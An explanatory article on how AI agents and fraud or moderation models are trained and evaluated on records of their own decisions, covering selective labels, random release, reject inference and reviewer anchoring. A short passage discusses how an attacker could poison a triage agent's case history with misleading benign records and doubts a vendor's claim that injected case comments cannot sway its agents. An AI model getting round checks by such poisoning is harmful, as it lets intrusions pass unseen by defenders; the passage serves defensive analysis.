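# Training AI Systems on Records of Their Own Decisions

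## How records of an agent's work become training data

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that works through a task in several steps and acts on the result. Agents now close security alerts, block payments, remove posts and write code. Each action leaves a stored record of the work, called an operational record, such as an alert with its verdict. Companies increasingly use these records to train and test later versions of the same agent. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's decisions change the data that it or its successor later learns from.

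Companies reuse records of real work because they are current and cover the cases an organisation actually meets, and because separate annotation projects are slow. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb needed three months to update its customer-support models from data annotated offline, and that collecting the annotations during live support work cut the cycle to weeks. But the agent helped to make these records. If it closes an attack as harmless and nobody notices, the case goes into the archive as harmless, and a later version may learn from it to close such attacks.

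### The loop in six steps

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Automatic detection rules send the team alerts, most of them false alarms, and sorting the alerts is called triage. When an agent does the triage, records of its work can later be used to train it.

1. An event occurs. An employee logs in from a new country, say, and a detection rule raises an alert.
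2. The agent decides. It gathers evidence and either closes the alert or escalates it to a human analyst.
3. The case system stores a record: the alert, the evidence, the agent's verdict and whatever an analyst did afterwards.
4. A person or a program attaches a label, which is the answer that later training or testing will treat as correct, such as "attack" or "benign". Often the label is simply the verdict already on file.
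5. Someone, or some filter, selects which labelled records enter a dataset.
6. Developers use the dataset to produce a new model, which then meets the next event.

A good deal of information can be lost when records are stored, labelled and selected. Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, released a technical preview of triage agents called AlertZero in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog*, describes three levels of autonomy. In Manual mode, an analyst must approve each proposed action. In Assisted mode, the agents investigate detection rules and gaps in coverage independently, but changes need approval. In Supervised mode, they carry out selected actions and analysts review the results afterwards. When an analyst approves an action, the system runs it with that analyst's privileges and records it as the analyst's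 decision. This makes someone accountable for the action, but it complicates training, because an analyst who investigated for half an hour and one who glanced at the proposal and approved it leave the same kind of entry, unless another field preserves what the agent proposed.

The Airbnb system shows the whole cycle in live operation, including selection. It drafts two replies to each customer message. The support employee marks which is better, whether they adopted it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what was missing. Forty employees did this across more than 5,000 cases. Fixed rules and a second language model, used as a judge, then filtered the annotations. With the judge switched on, filtering removed 14.3% of the examples for training the models that find and rank documents, and 34.5% of those for training the model that writes replies. So one model drafted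 the replies that employees compared, and another helped determine which of their annotations were used. By Airbnb's measures, the retrained system was better. People preferred the retrained model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. The feedback loop carried real corrections from staff into the model, so such a loop is not a fault in itself.

### A thousand alerts

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into fixed classes, typically by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A triage agent is a classifier when it chooses between "attack" and "benign". A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier flags as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it passes as harmless. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags.

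Suppose a triage agent receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are attacks. It escalates 100 and closes 900.

| | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalated | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| Closed | 6 | 894 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 86 are false positives and the 6 are false negatives. Precision is 14/100, or 14%, and recall is 14/20, or 70%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 908/1,000, or 90.8%. Accuracy is close to useless on its own when events are rare, because an agent that closed every alert here unread would score 98%.

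If analysts examine all 100 escalated alerts and label them correctly, and nobody looks at the 900 closed ones again, the file at the end of the day will contain 14 attacks and 986 benign alerts. The true counts are 20 and 980. Only 6 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of 0.6% that would pass most data-quality checks. But those six are 30% of all the attacks, and anyone who computes the agent's recall from the file will get 14 out of 14, or 100%.

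More data of the same kind will not fix this, because the six errors are systematic. They are attacks that this agent cannot recognise, and it will miss similar ones tomorrow. After 30 days the file holds 420 attacks labelled correctly and 180 labelled "benign", and a successor that fits the file closely will learn to close alerts like those 180. If developers use the agent's own verdicts as labels instead of the analysts' findings, the daily file has 92 wrong labels, because the 86 false alarms are also recorded as attacks. The labels improve somewhat if a missed attack does visible damage and someone corrects the record. Statisticians call this problem selective labels: the true outcome is seen only for cases decided one way. Lenders, for example, see it only for the loans they granted.

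### Three routes back to the agent

A stored record can affect a later agent through the model's weights, the text the agent reads before it acts, or the tests developers use to choose among versions. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026) similarly divides agent learning into changes to the model's weights, the "harness" (the code and standing instructions that drive the agent) and the context (further instructions, memory and skills, which are written instruction files the agent loads for a task). He notes that all of this learning relies on traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. When contamination is the concern, the harness and the context can be grouped together, because changing either leaves the weights unchanged.

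A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already had general training and trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, adjusting the weights so that its outputs become more like the examples. The amount of data varies widely. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an internal assistant at NVIDIA that serves over 30,000 employees. Three months of use produced 495 examples of failure, and the company fine-tuned individual components to address them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes developers who log millions of conversations with real users and use them to keep updating their training sets.

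CrowdStrike, a security company, uses this route for a triage agent called Charlotte AI. Its managed service, Falcon Complete, employs analysts who handle intrusions for customers. *Inside CrowdStrike's Science-Backed Approach to Building Expert SOC Agents* (CrowdStrike, 2025) explains that these analysts review Charlotte AI's outputs in their daily work, and that the interactions add to a growing body of training data. In a companion piece on its "human-AI feedback loop", CrowdStrike says that the analysts score the agent's decisions during real intrusions, and that it uses the scores to correct the agent's performance and detect drift. This is much better than training on raw verdicts, because experts can overrule the agent and record why.

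Expert review helps with the six missed attacks only if the experts look at alerts the agent closed. CrowdStrike expects that, as the agent takes over simple detections, analysts will shift their attention to more valuable ones and so produce richer data. This would improve the data on hard cases, but analysts would also look at fewer closed alerts. Missed attacks are among those alerts because they looked simple to the agent. Routinely checking a random sample of closed alerts would address this problem. CrowdStrike describes continuous review but does not specify how it chooses which decisions to review.

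More sensitive detection rules have always raised recall but lowered precision, leaving analysts with more false alarms. CrowdStrike also argues that if an agent can triage accurately at almost unlimited scale, a team can make its rules more sensitive and let the agent handle the false alarms. In the example of 1,000 alerts, suppose the more sensitive rules now raise alerts on 24 attacks a day and the agent still catches 70% of them. Analysts then see about 17 attacks instead of 14, which is a real gain, but about 7 attacks a day, up from 6, go into the file as benign. The agent would probably catch less than 70%, because the extra alerts come from weaker signals.

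Elastic's internal security team gives its agents records of past cases as context, without changing the model's weights. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, published in August 2026, describes how a workflow responds to an alert by fetching the written investigation guide for the detection rule, some facts about the user (for example, whether they joined recently or are about to leave) and the cases closed in the past 30 days on the same rule. Each past case includes the agents' verdict and the reason the analyst chose for closing it. An agent called Pattern Finder looks for patterns in these cases, an investigating agent runs queries and reaches a verdict, and a summarising agent writes a comment for the analyst. If the agents called a certain kind of alert suspicious last week but the analysts kept closing it as a false positive, an agent handling that kind of alert this week reads the analysts'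 notes before it decides.

Agreement between the agents' verdicts and the analysts' closure reasons rose from 60% to 92%, although the team had not switched models. It is hard to say how much of this large improvement came from the past cases, because the team also added the guides and the user data. In the 60% period, the analysts distrusted the AI summaries and had stopped reading them, so their closure reasons were close to independent labels. Once the summaries improved, analysts began to check the summary and close the case straight away, so some of the later agreement may reflect the summaries' influence on their closure reasons.

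In its prompt for Pattern Finder, Elastic says that the analyst's chosen reason and written summary should "be seen as the truth". Yet analysts can now press a button in the chat program Slack, labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", and a workflow assigns them the case, fills out the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. A later agent may therefore find machine-written notes where human judgment should be. A post in Musquez, *Articles by Maggie Musquez*, concerns the team's later decision to let AI close 12% of cases on its own.

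Elastic's history is also selective. According to Elastic's earlier account of the same pipeline, fixed database queries close obvious false positives before any agent investigates. The 30-day lookup includes only alerts that analysts or workflows tied to a case, so the history the agents read leaves out all others. The pipeline does pass along both the total number of alerts for the rule and the number worked in cases, which shows the size of the gap.

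Errors are easier to clean up in context than in weights, because anyone can open a past case and read it, and a wrong closure drops out of the lookup after 30 days. Its effect may last longer, however. If the agent follows the wrong precedent on day 20, the new closure carries the error forward for another 30 days, and so on for as long as similar alerts keep coming.

Records in a test set don't change the agent's behaviour, but they influence which version developers release. CrowdStrike tests its agents against the decisions of the Falcon Complete team, so its figure of over 98% accuracy measures agreement with that team. Airbnb split its live annotations by time, using 90% for training and 10% for evaluation. If a new version catches all 20 attacks among the 1,000 alerts, a test on the uncorrected file will count six of those correct detections as false positives.

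### The loop among other feedback loops

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had studied such loops well before agents came into use. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general scheme. A person has some underlying property *θ*, such as the ability to repay a loan. The system receives measured features *x*, such as a credit score, and a model *f* uses them to compute a prediction *ŷ* of the outcome *y*, which here is repayment. A rule turns the prediction into a decision *d*, for instance by granting the loan when *ŷ* exceeds a threshold. Feedback exists when *d* affects some earlier part of this chain, and the type of loop depends on which part is affected.

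| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who comes before the system next | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person's underlying property, *θ* | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measured features, *x* | A borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises |
| ML model | The training or validation data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |
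| Outcome | The outcome itself, *y* | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |

In this scheme, training or testing an agent on records of its own decisions is an ML model feedback loop. If a case and its label enter the dataset regardless of what the system decided, no such loop exists, however often developers retrain. The concern is therefore the data's dependence on the system's decisions. Elastic's arrangement is strictly a feature loop, because its past closures become part of the input for the next alert and never enter a training set.

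Triage also differs from lending in what the decision leaves in the data. In the examples that Pagan and colleagues give for the ML model loop, the decision determines whether an outcome is recorded. A rejected applicant produces no repayment record, so the lender's data is missing that outcome. A closed alert does produce a record, labelled "benign", but the label may be false.

The difference affects how far we can rely on their simulation. They modelled a platform that recommends a single item to two groups of users, one keener on it than the other, and that learns a user's reaction only after showing the item. Prediction error quickly fell to about zero for the keener group. For the other group it stayed high in the short and medium term but vanished in the long run. Noise in the measurements occasionally led the platform to show the item to someone in the less keen group, and those reactions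 gradually corrected the model. This suggests that a little accidental exploration can undo the damage. But the platform added only observed reactions to its data. In the triage file, an attack that the agent escalates by luck is outnumbered by similar attacks already labelled "benign", so the correction will be slower if it comes at all.

### Errors and adversaries

Wrong labels can get into the file through the agent's own mistakes, as with the six attacks, or through poisoning, in which an adversary arranges for misleading records to enter. Pagan and colleagues distinguish feedback loops, which follow from the ordinary dynamics of repeated decisions, from poisoning, which is malicious manipulation from outside, though both alter the training data and can end in similar results. They also discuss people who react strategically to a system, such as borrowers who open extra credit lines to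 look more creditworthy, but they list none of the 24 papers they reviewed as describing a strategic version of the ML model loop.

The distinction matters because a random re-examination of closed alerts will find an agent's own errors in proportion to their number, while an adversary can choose records that would survive re-examination. Elastic gives, as an example of helpful history, a rule that has fired 50 times with 48 false positives. An attacker able to trigger that rule with harmless activity could manufacture such a history, and all 48 labels would be correct.

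As a precaution, Elastic gives Pattern Finder no tools and no way to run queries, so the agent can do little harm directly. Elastic writes that this ensures injected content cannot override the agent's behaviour. That claim seems too strong, because Pattern Finder still reads case comments and passes its conclusions straight to the agent that decides the verdict.

The two sources also soon mix. An attacker who discovers by chance one of the six kinds of attack that the agent closes doesn't need to plant anything. Each further attempt succeeds and adds another "benign" record to the file.

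## Blocked payments, removed posts and the outcomes nobody sees

Payment companies usually learn that a payment was fraudulent through a chargeback, in which a cardholder disputes a purchase they never made and the bank reverses the payment. If the company's model blocks a payment, there is nothing to dispute, so the company never finds out whether the buyer was a thief or the cardholder.

The hidden errors here are false positives, honest purchases that the model blocked, rather than missed attacks as in the triage example. Because the company does not know how many of the blocked payments were fraud, it cannot compute the model's precision or recall.

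The surviving records also mislead the next model. Suppose 1,000 payments in a month come through an anonymising proxy, a service that hides the buyer's location, and 600 of them are fraudulent. The current model treats proxies as a sign of fraud and blocks 700 of the payments, including 590 of the frauds. It allows the other 300 because they look safe in other ways, but ten of them turn out to be fraudulent. A new model trained only on allowed payments will learn from data in which about 3% of proxy payments are fraudulent, when the true rate is 60%, because the data omits the 590 frauds that were blocked. Once it replaces the current model, it will probably let many similar frauds through.

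What happens next depends on how much old data the company keeps. If it trains only on recent months, the frauds return, and a later model has to relearn the pattern from chargebacks that the company pays for. If it keeps everything, the model retains what it learned about the proxies, but a mistaken block can last indefinitely. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated this for a lender. They took a group that made up 15% of applicants and removed all its good borrowers from the first training set. In one version of the simulation, the lender approved nobody from that group over 12 rounds of retraining. With representative starting data, it approved 58.6% of the group.

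The model looked more accurate on the lender's own records than it really was. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. The AUC was 0.795 on the lender's records and 0.671 on an unbiased sample.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a single round of retraining on accepted cases can move a model as far from the best one as its parameters allow. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten have the feature *x* = −1 and the rest have *x* = 1. The model gives each applicant the score *θx*, where *θ* lies between 0 and some maximum *B*, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. If the lender could see every outcome, the best *θ* would be 0, which accepts everyone. But a lender that starts with any *θ*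 above 0 accepts only the applicants with *x* = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes *θ* up to *B*, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90%, who would also have repaid. The example is artificial, since this model cannot represent the fact that everyone repays, and the proof does not show how often such failures occur.

### Labels that arrive late

Even an allowed payment has no reliable label at first. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018 about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat notes that a cardholder may take a week or two months to notice a fraudulent charge. Until then, the charge looks like a good payment in the data. For a model built at the end of December, he describes training on payments up to September, validating on October and leaving out the last 60 days. Investigators can label payments sooner. *Machine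 Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, puts manual investigations at minutes to days and outside notifications of fraud at days to weeks.

Waiting makes the labels more accurate but also older. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that a company cannot certify the risk of today's automatic decisions from past labels alone. Its observations so far would be consistent with every payment it is now approving being good, or with every one being fraudulent. To conclude anything about today's risk, the company has to assume a limit on how fast the fraud rate can change.

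Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. It takes an upper bound on the error rate from randomly chosen audits, adds an allowance for each month of the evidence's average age, and permits automation only if the sum stays within the company's limit. If the limit is 1%, the evidence is three months old on average and the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, the upper bound from the audits must be at most 0.7%. In tests on three financial-crime datasets with simulated audits, the method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions, assuming no drift. More audits helped up to a point, after which they took more human work than the extra automation saved.

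### Removed posts and closed alerts

Removing a post hides less evidence than blocking a payment. The platform still has the text or picture, and whether it broke the rules depends mostly on the content, so a second moderator can check the decision without restoring the post. But readers can no longer report the post, and nobody can observe whether a rumour in it would have led to harassment.

Appeals supply some of the missing labels. If an author appeals and a different reviewer restores the post, the platform has found a false positive. But authors choose whether to appeal. Some do not know that they can or no longer care, while a spammer may use a script to contest every removal. The share of appeals that succeed is therefore a poor estimate of the share of removals that were wrong, and the absence of an appeal is weak evidence that a removal was correct.

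With security alerts, the uncertain cases are the ones the agent closed. A breach discovered later can give a closed alert its true label, provided that investigators trace the intrusion back to the alert and correct the old verdict in the case system. Such labels are few and late, and they skew towards attacks that did visible damage, since a quiet theft of data may never be discovered. The lack of a breach doesn't show that an alert was harmless, because the attacker may have failed for an unrelated reason. The company can at least reopen the case for as long as it keeps the logs, whereas reviewing a blocked payment won't settle what the payment would have done.

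### Stripe's random releases

Stripe ran into this problem when it replaced its first fraud model. In Manapat's account, that model scored each payment, and Stripe blocked those that scored above 50. A year later, the team trained a new model with the same features and algorithm on data one year newer. It did much worse in validation and then in production. The first model had learned from payments that no model had filtered, but the second learned only from payments the first had allowed. Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt, but not that this explains so large a drop.

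To approximate the payments it would have seen without any blocking, Stripe randomly let through 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked and waited for the outcomes. Each released payment represents 20 payments with scores above 50 (1/0.05 = 20), so it gets a weight of 20 in training and validation. Payments that the model would have allowed anyway get a weight of 1, and the data excludes payments that stayed blocked.

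This is a case of inverse-probability weighting. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the company lets payment *i* through, fixed before the draw, and let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it does not. Let *z*ᵢ be whatever the company wants to add up over all payments, for instance 1 for a fraud and 0 for a good payment. The estimated total is

*T̂* = Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) *z*ᵢ

*R*ᵢ equals 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, so the average of *R*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ over repeated draws is 1, and the estimate is right on average however accurate the model's scores are. For training, *z*ᵢ is the model's loss on payment *i*, the number that training is meant to reduce.

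The method works only if every *p*ᵢ is known and greater than zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the corresponding assumptions for non-randomised data. Among cases with the same recorded features, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Analysts can violate the first condition by acting on something they saw but did not record. A fixed blocking threshold violates the second. Random release satisfies both by design.

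Suppose 10,000 payments exceed the threshold, the company releases 500 of them at random, and 200 of the 500 prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 of the 10,000, so the company estimates that the full group contains 200 × 20 = 4,000 frauds and 300 × 20 = 6,000 good payments. The model's precision is about 40%, so the company would block three good payments for every two frauds it stopped.

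The sampling error is moderate. The standard error of the 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, which is about 220 payments. The 95% interval for the number of frauds is roughly 3,570 to 4,430. If payments below the threshold produced another 1,000 chargebacks, total fraud would be about 5,000 payments and the model's recall would be about 80%, with a range of 78% to 82%.

This calculation treats the 500 outcomes as independent. They may not be, because a thief whose card fails will often try it again. If the 500 releases came from 100 buyers who each made five attempts with the same outcome, the company would effectively have 100 observations, and the standard error would rise from 220 payments to 490. Manapat addresses this by making one random decision for a whole checkout session.

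### Releases that depend on the score

If the company releases 5% of blocked payments at every score, it will release many that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends lowering the release probability as the score rises. The company would release many payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. The formula stays the same, but each payment now has its own weight. The company must log the release probability, the score, the action the model proposed and the action taken.

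With that log, the company can evaluate a blocking rule that it has never used. Manapat gives a toy example with four observed payments. Two scored below 50 and have a weight of 1 each, and one of these was fraudulent. The other two scored above 50, but Stripe released them anyway. One was good, with a weight of 4, and the other was fraudulent, with a score of 65 and a weight of 5. Blocking above 50 has an estimated precision of 5/9, or 56%, and a recall of 5/6, meaning it catches 5/6 of the fraud. Raising the threshold to 62 lets the good payment through, so precision rises to 100% while recall stays the same. A real decision needs far more than four payments, but with millions the company can use the same calculation to compare any number of candidate models on one set of released payments.

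Large weights make the estimates noisy. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's precision and recall, tracked over a rolling 90-day window, jumped whenever one such payment entered or left the window. Analysts usually measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the logged payments with replacement and recalculates the figures each time. Reducing the uncertainty requires more releases or a flatter curve, and either means paying for more fraud. Tax and colleagues list this trade-off as an open research problem, since removing all the bias may leave estimates so noisy that the resulting model is worse.

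Concentrating releases near the threshold will also rarely reach a group that the model rejects with confidence. Chien and colleagues tried favouring the applicants with the lowest scores instead. In the simulation described above, this raised approvals in the excluded group to 21.3%, against 14.6% when the lender released 1% of rejected applicants uniformly. In another version of the simulation, uniform release did better, with 12.3% against 1.2%. A mixture of the two seems sensible where a company does not know whom its model is wrongly excluding. Outcomes for small groups will accumulate slowly in any case. If a lender rejects 100 people per round and releases 1% of them, a group that makes up 1% of rejections will supply about one outcome every 100 rounds.

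### Exploring by investigation

Companies can sometimes get a label by investigating a case instead of letting it through. An insurer learns whether a claim was fraudulent by investigating it, but has to choose which claims to investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, compared two rules for choosing in simulations of 1,000 investigations each. When the insurer always chose the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, it kept investigating the same kind of claim, and its model settled on the wrong parameters. Choosing claims at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability of fraud, let the model recover the true parameters.

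Results on real card data were less encouraging. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used 12 million transactions from 60 days of data from the payment processor Worldline. Investigators could check 100 cases a day. Detection was significantly worse when five of those checks went to randomly chosen transactions than when all 100 went to the riskiest ones.

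The two findings are compatible. About 0.2% of the Worldline transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find, on average, less than one fraud in 60 days. Exploration needs far fewer cases where fraud is reasonably common. Revelas and colleagues let the score guide the random choice, and Stripe draws its releases from payments its model already rates as suspicious. The best method Carcillo and colleagues found kept all 100 checks for the riskiest cases and added 1,000 random transactions a day to the training data as "genuine", without checking them. This works because so few of them are fraudulent, but it also trains the model to treat any new kind of fraud among them as genuine.

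### Recording every block as fraud

A company can avoid this expense by recording every blocked case as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) calls this common practice and tests its effects on more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large retail bank. The applications were made over eight months, and about 1% were fraudulent. The first model was trained on three months of correct labels, validated on the fourth month and tested on the fifth. Each new round moved these periods forward by one month, for four rounds in all. For later models, the "fraud" labels covered every application that an earlier model had flagged, rightly or wrongly, plus the frauds it had missed. In each round, the researchers set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of legitimate applicants in the validation month.

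Measured against the true labels, the false positive rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The bank would still have believed that its false positive rate was 5%, because the validation data contained the same false labels. For younger applicants the paper gives 15% for both rounds, which contradicts its statement that rates tripled and is probably a misprint. The gap between the age groups still tended to widen when each group had its own threshold. Discarding older training data brought the believed and actual rates closer together but widened the gap between the groups.

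When fraud is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most fraud labels wrong. Among 100,000 applications with 1% fraud, there are 1,000 frauds and 99,000 honest applicants. A model that flags 5% of the honest applicants adds 4,950 false "fraud" labels to the 1,000 true ones, so 83% of the fraud labels are wrong after one round. How these errors grow over further rounds depends on how the model's verdicts are fed back into training.

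A more precise model contaminates its data less, though still badly. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and wrongly blocked payments at 0.1% of legitimate ones. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and the model would block about 1,000 legitimate payments. Even if it also caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

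Current AI agents will use such labels when prompted to. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on simulated company data, includes a task in which the agent must decide which of 308 delivery couriers steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counted earlier couriers as thieves if the company's risk engine had deactivated them or its fraud desk had confirmed a theft. The models it built reached an AUC of 0.932 against those labels, a score that partly measures how well they reproduced the engine's past decisions. The prompt had recommended using this history, and the agent noted that the labels were only proxies for intent.

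### Inferring the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. In its simplest form, a model trained on accepted applicants scores the rejected ones, and the lender adds those with the most confident scores to the training data, treating the scores as labels.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tried a more elaborate version at eBay. They had 2.06 million allowed payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million payments that an older system had blocked. They trained a small neural network to pass or block each payment, once before the card issuer's authorisation and again after it. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network adjusts its decisions to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward for allowed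 payments depended on the known outcome, and a language model wrote a program to calculate the reward for blocked payments from other evidence. The language model proposed programs over 40 rounds, and the researchers trained a network with each valid program and fed the results back to the model.

The winning program relied mainly on the score from eBay's newest fraud model. The network earned a reward for blocking a payment if the score was above a threshold, and for letting it through if the score was below. The threshold varied with the type of buyer. The program ignored the old scores, although the researchers had expected disagreements between old and new scores to be informative.

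They tested the network on payments from April to July 2026. The table gives the share of blocked money that was fraudulent at settings that caught 80%, 85% or 90% of fraud by value.

| Fraud caught, by value | Production model | Trained on allowed payments only | Blocked payments added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

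Adding the blocked payments improved results by 4.7, 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points over the same method without them. Month by month, the new network did better in all four months at the 80% setting, but at 90% the network trained only on allowed payments did better in three of the four.

These gains are useful, but they do not show that the inferred outcomes were correct. The test used chargebacks as its fraud labels, and only completed payments can produce chargebacks. The network improved on the kind of payment that eBay already allowed. It is unknown whether the network judges blocked payments correctly, and any wrongful blocks would be among those. Qu and colleagues warn against treating these rewards as true labels. If the older system blocked payments because of something the new model does not observe, the inference can carry the older system's bias into the new model.

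Valdrighi and colleagues avoid guessing by training against the worst case. For each rejected applicant the lender states a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on the probability of repayment. With no knowledge at all these are 0 and 1. The model then minimises an upper limit on its expected loss across that range. For a standard linear classifier, one round of this training differs from training on all the true labels by at most

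(*R*/*γ*) · E[(1 − *O*)(*u* − *l*)]

Here *O* is 1 if the lender observes the outcome and 0 otherwise, E is the average over applicants, *R* limits the size of the features and *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The possible error shrinks when fewer outcomes are hidden or the bounds are tighter. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label available. But the guarantee depends on the bounds being right, and a lender that draws them from its own biased records is guessing again. Random releases could supply better bounds.

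### What a release costs, and who pays

In the example of 500 releases, the company knowingly let 200 frauds through. At an average of $100 each, they cost $20,000, partly offset by the profit on 300 good sales that the company would otherwise have lost. The company can set a budget for these losses in advance, and Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 a month. It can also cap the size of the payments it releases, though it then learns nothing about larger ones. This seems a reasonable price for a large processor to pay to learn how many honest customers it turns away.

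The losses may fall on someone other than the company training the model, though. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, merchants are ultimately responsible for payments they accept that are later disputed. A processor that releases suspicious payments to improve its own model should therefore reimburse the merchants or get their consent. In lending, Chien and colleagues point out that the borrower can also suffer, because someone who receives a loan by lottery and defaults ends up with a damaged credit record.

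Random release is much harder to justify for cyberattacks than for payments. A fraudulent payment costs roughly its own amount, but one successful intrusion can expose an entire network, so a budget can't reliably cap the loss. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of release, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one gets through, and an intruder may need only one. Releasing illegal content harms the people depicted or targeted, whom a refund cannot compensate, and knowingly restoring the material may itself be a crime.

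The need is also smaller in these cases, because the evidence is usually still available after the decision. An analyst can run a blocked file on an isolated machine, and a moderator can judge a removed post without republishing it. A company can recheck a random sample of closed alerts and removed posts and weight the findings by 1/*p*ᵢ, as Stripe does with its releases.

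## Agent verdicts reused as labels

In the example of 1,000 alerts a day, storing "closed" as "benign" mislabels 30% of the attacks. The harm depends on which attacks are mislabeled.

Suppose first that a clerk had mislabelled 30% of the attacks at random. About 70% of each kind of attack would still be labelled correctly. A model trained on these labels would estimate each alert's probability of being an attack at 0.7 times the true value, so it would still rank the alerts correctly, and developers could compensate by lowering the threshold for escalation. More data would make the estimates less noisy.

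An agent's errors tend to cluster, because it applies the same weights to similar evidence. Suppose that 30% of the attacks use stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and that the agent closes all of them as "benign". A model that fits these labels well will put the probability that such a case is an attack near zero. More data labeled this way would only make the model more certain. Lowering the alert threshold would not help either, because the model scores these attacks about the same as ordinary logins. Real agents' errors fall somewhere between random and fully consistent, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same alert. But *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that errors are more systematic when people correct machine-made labels than when they label from scratch.

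### When a person approves the verdict

The usual safeguard is a person who approves the verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that researchers built inside a security operations centre. It gathers evidence and drafts a report on an alert, and the analyst makes the final decision. These decisions can later become training data. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on agents for alert triage, describes an earlier system that closes benign alerts automatically by imitating analysts' past actions. If the analysts had been approving an agent's drafts, such a system would learn the agent's errors as if they were the analysts' own decisions.

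An approved verdict is an independent label only if the reviewer would have given the same answer without seeing it. That is doubtful because of anchoring, the tendency of reviewers to shift their judgment toward a suggestion they are shown. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this effect, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

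In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme normally counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. A third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and a fourth saw the suggested answers already highlighted in the interface. The researchers also ran versions with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

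The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the five annotators also applied, at three levels of agreement among them. The ranges cover the different ways of showing the suggestions.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the shift. Annotators were also slower with suggestions, taking 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain the difference. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so there is no sign that they had stopped reading.

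Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the labels using F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a single score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), between 0 and 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' answers were identical in both comparisons, so the entire gain came from the change in labels. The substance of the data changed too. The control group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

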